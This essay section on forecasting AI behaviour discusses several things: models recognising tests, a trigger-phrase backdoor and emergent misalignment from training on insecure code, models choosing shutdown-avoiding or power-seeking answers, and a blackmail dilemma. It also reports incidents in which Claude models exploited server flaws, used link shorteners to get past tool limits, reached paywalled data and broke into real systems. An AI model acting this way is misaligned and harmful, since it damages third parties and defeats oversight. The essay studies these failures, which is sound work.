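Testers can look for signs of recognition in the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, but this may be getting less reliable because models may be doing more and more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this concern as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, now works more on immediate safety problems. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

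### Forecasting behaviour that is too rare to see

Even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, there may be too few tests to catch a rare behaviour. Suppose the accounts agent handles 1,000 test messages without paying anyone it shouldn't. The manager can then be 95% confident that it makes such a payment in response to fewer than about 3 messages in 1,000. If the office gets 100,000 messages a year, there could still be nearly 300 such payments a year.

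*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from each test. A language model can answer the same message differently each time, so a message that has produced a safe answer may still have a small chance of producing an unsafe one. The researchers estimated this chance for every message, either by asking for many answers or by reading the probabilities from the network. They then measured how quickly the chance rises among the riskiest messages in the sample, and assumed that the pattern would continue beyond the sample.

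Let p be the chance of an unsafe answer to a message so risky that only one in n is at least as bad. Their assumption is that, for large n,

log(1/p) = c / nᵏ

where c and k are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest messages in the sample. This comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate how high a river might rise in a thousand years from a much shorter record. Say that the accounts agent has a 0.1% chance of paying wrongly in response to the worst message in 100, and a 1% chance for the worst in 1,000. With logarithms to base 10, log(1/p) has gone from 3 to 2, so it falls by a third each time n grows tenfold.

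| Message | log(1/p) | Chance that the agent pays wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Worst in 100 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| Worst in 1,000 (measured) | 2 | 1% |
| Worst in 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | 5% |
| Worst in 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | 13% |
| Worst in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 0.59 | 26% |

The manager would never have seen a message with anything like a one in four chance of causing a wrong payment, but she could forecast that one will turn up among the next million. Small chances also add up. If each of 100,000 messages had only a one in 100,000 chance of causing a wrong payment, there would be a 63% chance of at least one wrong payment.

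Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. Across all their settings, though, the average error was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the risk scores of all requests followed a bell curve.

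They also tested for misaligned actions. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs, such as medical or sales assistant, and different personalities. They then asked it multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They tried to forecast the highest probability of the model choosing that answer under any of the instructions. Their forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

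Those figures come from Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers. The full paper also reports the errors for questions where no instructions in the sample had pushed the probability above one half. These are the questions that matter for a forecast, because in the others the behaviour has already appeared. The method's average error on them was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. An error of 0.14 often leaves it unclear whether the model will choose the misaligned answer. If the forecast is 0.4, the true probability could easily be 0.54. The method had a much bigger advantage in forecasting how common such instructions would be, where it was typically wrong by a factor of about 11 and the simpler method by a factor of more than 10,000.

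All of these forecasts assume that later messages come from the same distribution as the sample, and Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when that assumption fails. They point out that attackers may adapt to a model and that people may put it to new uses. In the running example, the manager might use the method to estimate how often her agent will make a bad payment in response to the office's usual mail, but a message that a thief writes to cause such a payment isn't part of the usual mail. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, also propose a way to measure how often a model produces rare harmful outputs, but she couldn't predict what the thief will write from better measurements of the old messages.

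### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Training can change a model's behavior in ways that hardly anyone expected. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an experiment in which they further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing computer code with security holes and not mentioning them. They then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with code. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as writing that AI should enslave humans or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

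In a variation, the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but a model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned, so the code alone wasn't responsible. A common explanation is that examples of an assistant quietly harming its user teach the network something about what kind of character the assistant is, and the network then plays that character in other situations.

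In another variation, the code was insecure only when the request contained a trigger phrase. The trained model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal. This is a small-scale example of Hubinger's RSA-2048 problem, because somebody who didn't know the phrase could have tested the model for a long time without finding anything wrong.

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Before publishing it, they showed AI researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real ones very surprising. This tested the field's understanding more fairly than asking people afterwards, when the explanation about characters makes the result look natural. But this is only one result, which the team chose to write about because it was striking, so it can't show how often researchers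 are wrong about what training will do.

Training on the same examples can also lead to different behaviour in different models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that discussed how the models were supposed to behave, then gave them the usual training on examples of good behaviour. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on the earlier documents. A forecaster who studied only the examples would have had to make the same prediction about both. The result also limits the use of a twin, which would need the same training history as the original, not just the same final examples.

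### Training on good behaviour and on the reasons for it

A model would be easier to predict if developers could train it so that its good behaviour carried over to new situations. Anthropic has tried several ways of doing this, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares how well they worked.

The main test put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, the model works for a company where an engineer is about to wipe it. It learns from emails that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage a competitor's research or frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did the wrong thing 22% of the time on average. Its initial training ended before these dilemmas were published, so that training couldn't have included descriptions of them.

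The researchers first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which the assistant behaved well, but this helped surprisingly little. Training on responses in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons worked much better. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, so the model never has to decide what to do itself.

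| Training examples | Amount of text (word pieces) | Wrong action in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, but more of them | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was the least like the test, but training on it got the same result as the largest set of dilemmas with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The benefit also carried over better to a separate automated audit for many kinds of misbehaviour, where the model trained on advice did best overall. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without reducing misalignment in the audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.

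Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail was close to zero. But it misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. Sonnet 4.5 may have scored well because its training included similar cases or because it recognised the tests. Either would be a reason not to expect it to behave the same way in an office.

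Two other methods used material even less like the test. In one experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The model also improved faster when researchers added descriptions of software tools to ordinary training conversations, even though the tools were of no use there.

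Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem was a gap in the training. Nearly all of Sonnet 4's safety training had consisted of chats, so when it was acting alone with a company's email, it reverted to what it had learned from the internet about how AI characters behave in dramatic stories. As evidence, they found that it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

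The comparison between dilemmas with and without reasons is good evidence that something in the explanations helps, because the assistant behaved well in both sets. Why the advice was so effective is less clear. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote every answer to fit the constitution more closely. When the researchers left that step out, the model did the wrong thing 19% of the time, almost as often as with no extra training. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it probably changed the answers in other ways too.

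The researchers call several of these results surprising. They say that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, and that this limits their ability to predict what the methods will do in new settings. So the study shows that developers can make good conduct carry over further, but not that they can predict how far it will carry over. The detailed experiments also used older and mostly smaller Claude models. Anthropic saw improvements when it applied the methods to its later models, but it has no systematic evidence about how the effect changes with model size.

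In December 2026 Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. That August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had reported more encouraging results in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten known failures, such as deceiving or flattering users. The best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with many exchanges, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

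These findings don't necessarily conflict, because "new" means something different in each. Chen and colleagues' agents knew which failure they were trying to fix, and the new tests were for that same failure. Kutasov and colleagues covered a larger change, from giving advice to taking action, but they had also chosen their target in advance and could keep adjusting the training until they reached it. Lindsey was writing about character as a whole, which has to hold up in situations nobody has picked out. The forged message is one of those situations, unless someone at the developer has thought of it.

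### Unintended actions on real systems

In 2026, developers and outside testers reported several cases in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of action. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

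Anthropic had already reported more serious incidents that year. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was connected to the real internet by mistake. A model may therefore behave worse if it takes a real situation for a test, though it may behave better if it recognises a test. A forecaster who knows only that models can recognise tests can't tell whether their test scores will be too high or too low.

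In a separate case, AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

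That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. By contrast, when Anthropic searched roughly 481 million records of its models' work, it found its four incidents and no others as serious, a rate of fewer than one in 100 million. Both figures may be correct, because most of the 481 million records came from work that gave the model little opportunity to break into anything, while the 43 runs came from a task that invited it to try. Neither figure would help the shipping company much, because its agent will have real access to the internet and to a bank account but no instructions to hack anything.

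*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents reported that summer partly to motivated reasoning and partly to a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both tendencies in its system cards, the reports it publishes with each new model. The cases it reported in October look like milder examples of the second tendency, since in most of them Claude worked around an obstacle.

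Like Tom's forecast that long jobs fail more often than short ones, this was general and loose and turned out to be right, but it didn't specify which systems a model would break into or when. It is also weaker evidence of foresight than it may seem, because system cards describe so many tendencies that one of them will probably fit any incident after the fact. To judge how well the cards predict, somebody would have to list the tendencies in advance, say what each one implies about real use, and count those that never appeared in real use.

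Anthropic's investigations come close to meeting Hubinger's weaker standard, which requires developers to explain each failure after it happens. The failures so far have been recoverable. But explaining a past failure helps people predict the next one only if they can extend the explanation to the new case. A manager who reads that a system is "willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task" must still work out whether clearing an inbox by six o'clock is a narrow task.

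Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic had cut off live web access in its internal evaluations by the time of its October report. This protects the owners of real websites. It also makes the tests less like the work of an agent with live access, and may make it easier for a model to detect that the websites aren't real.
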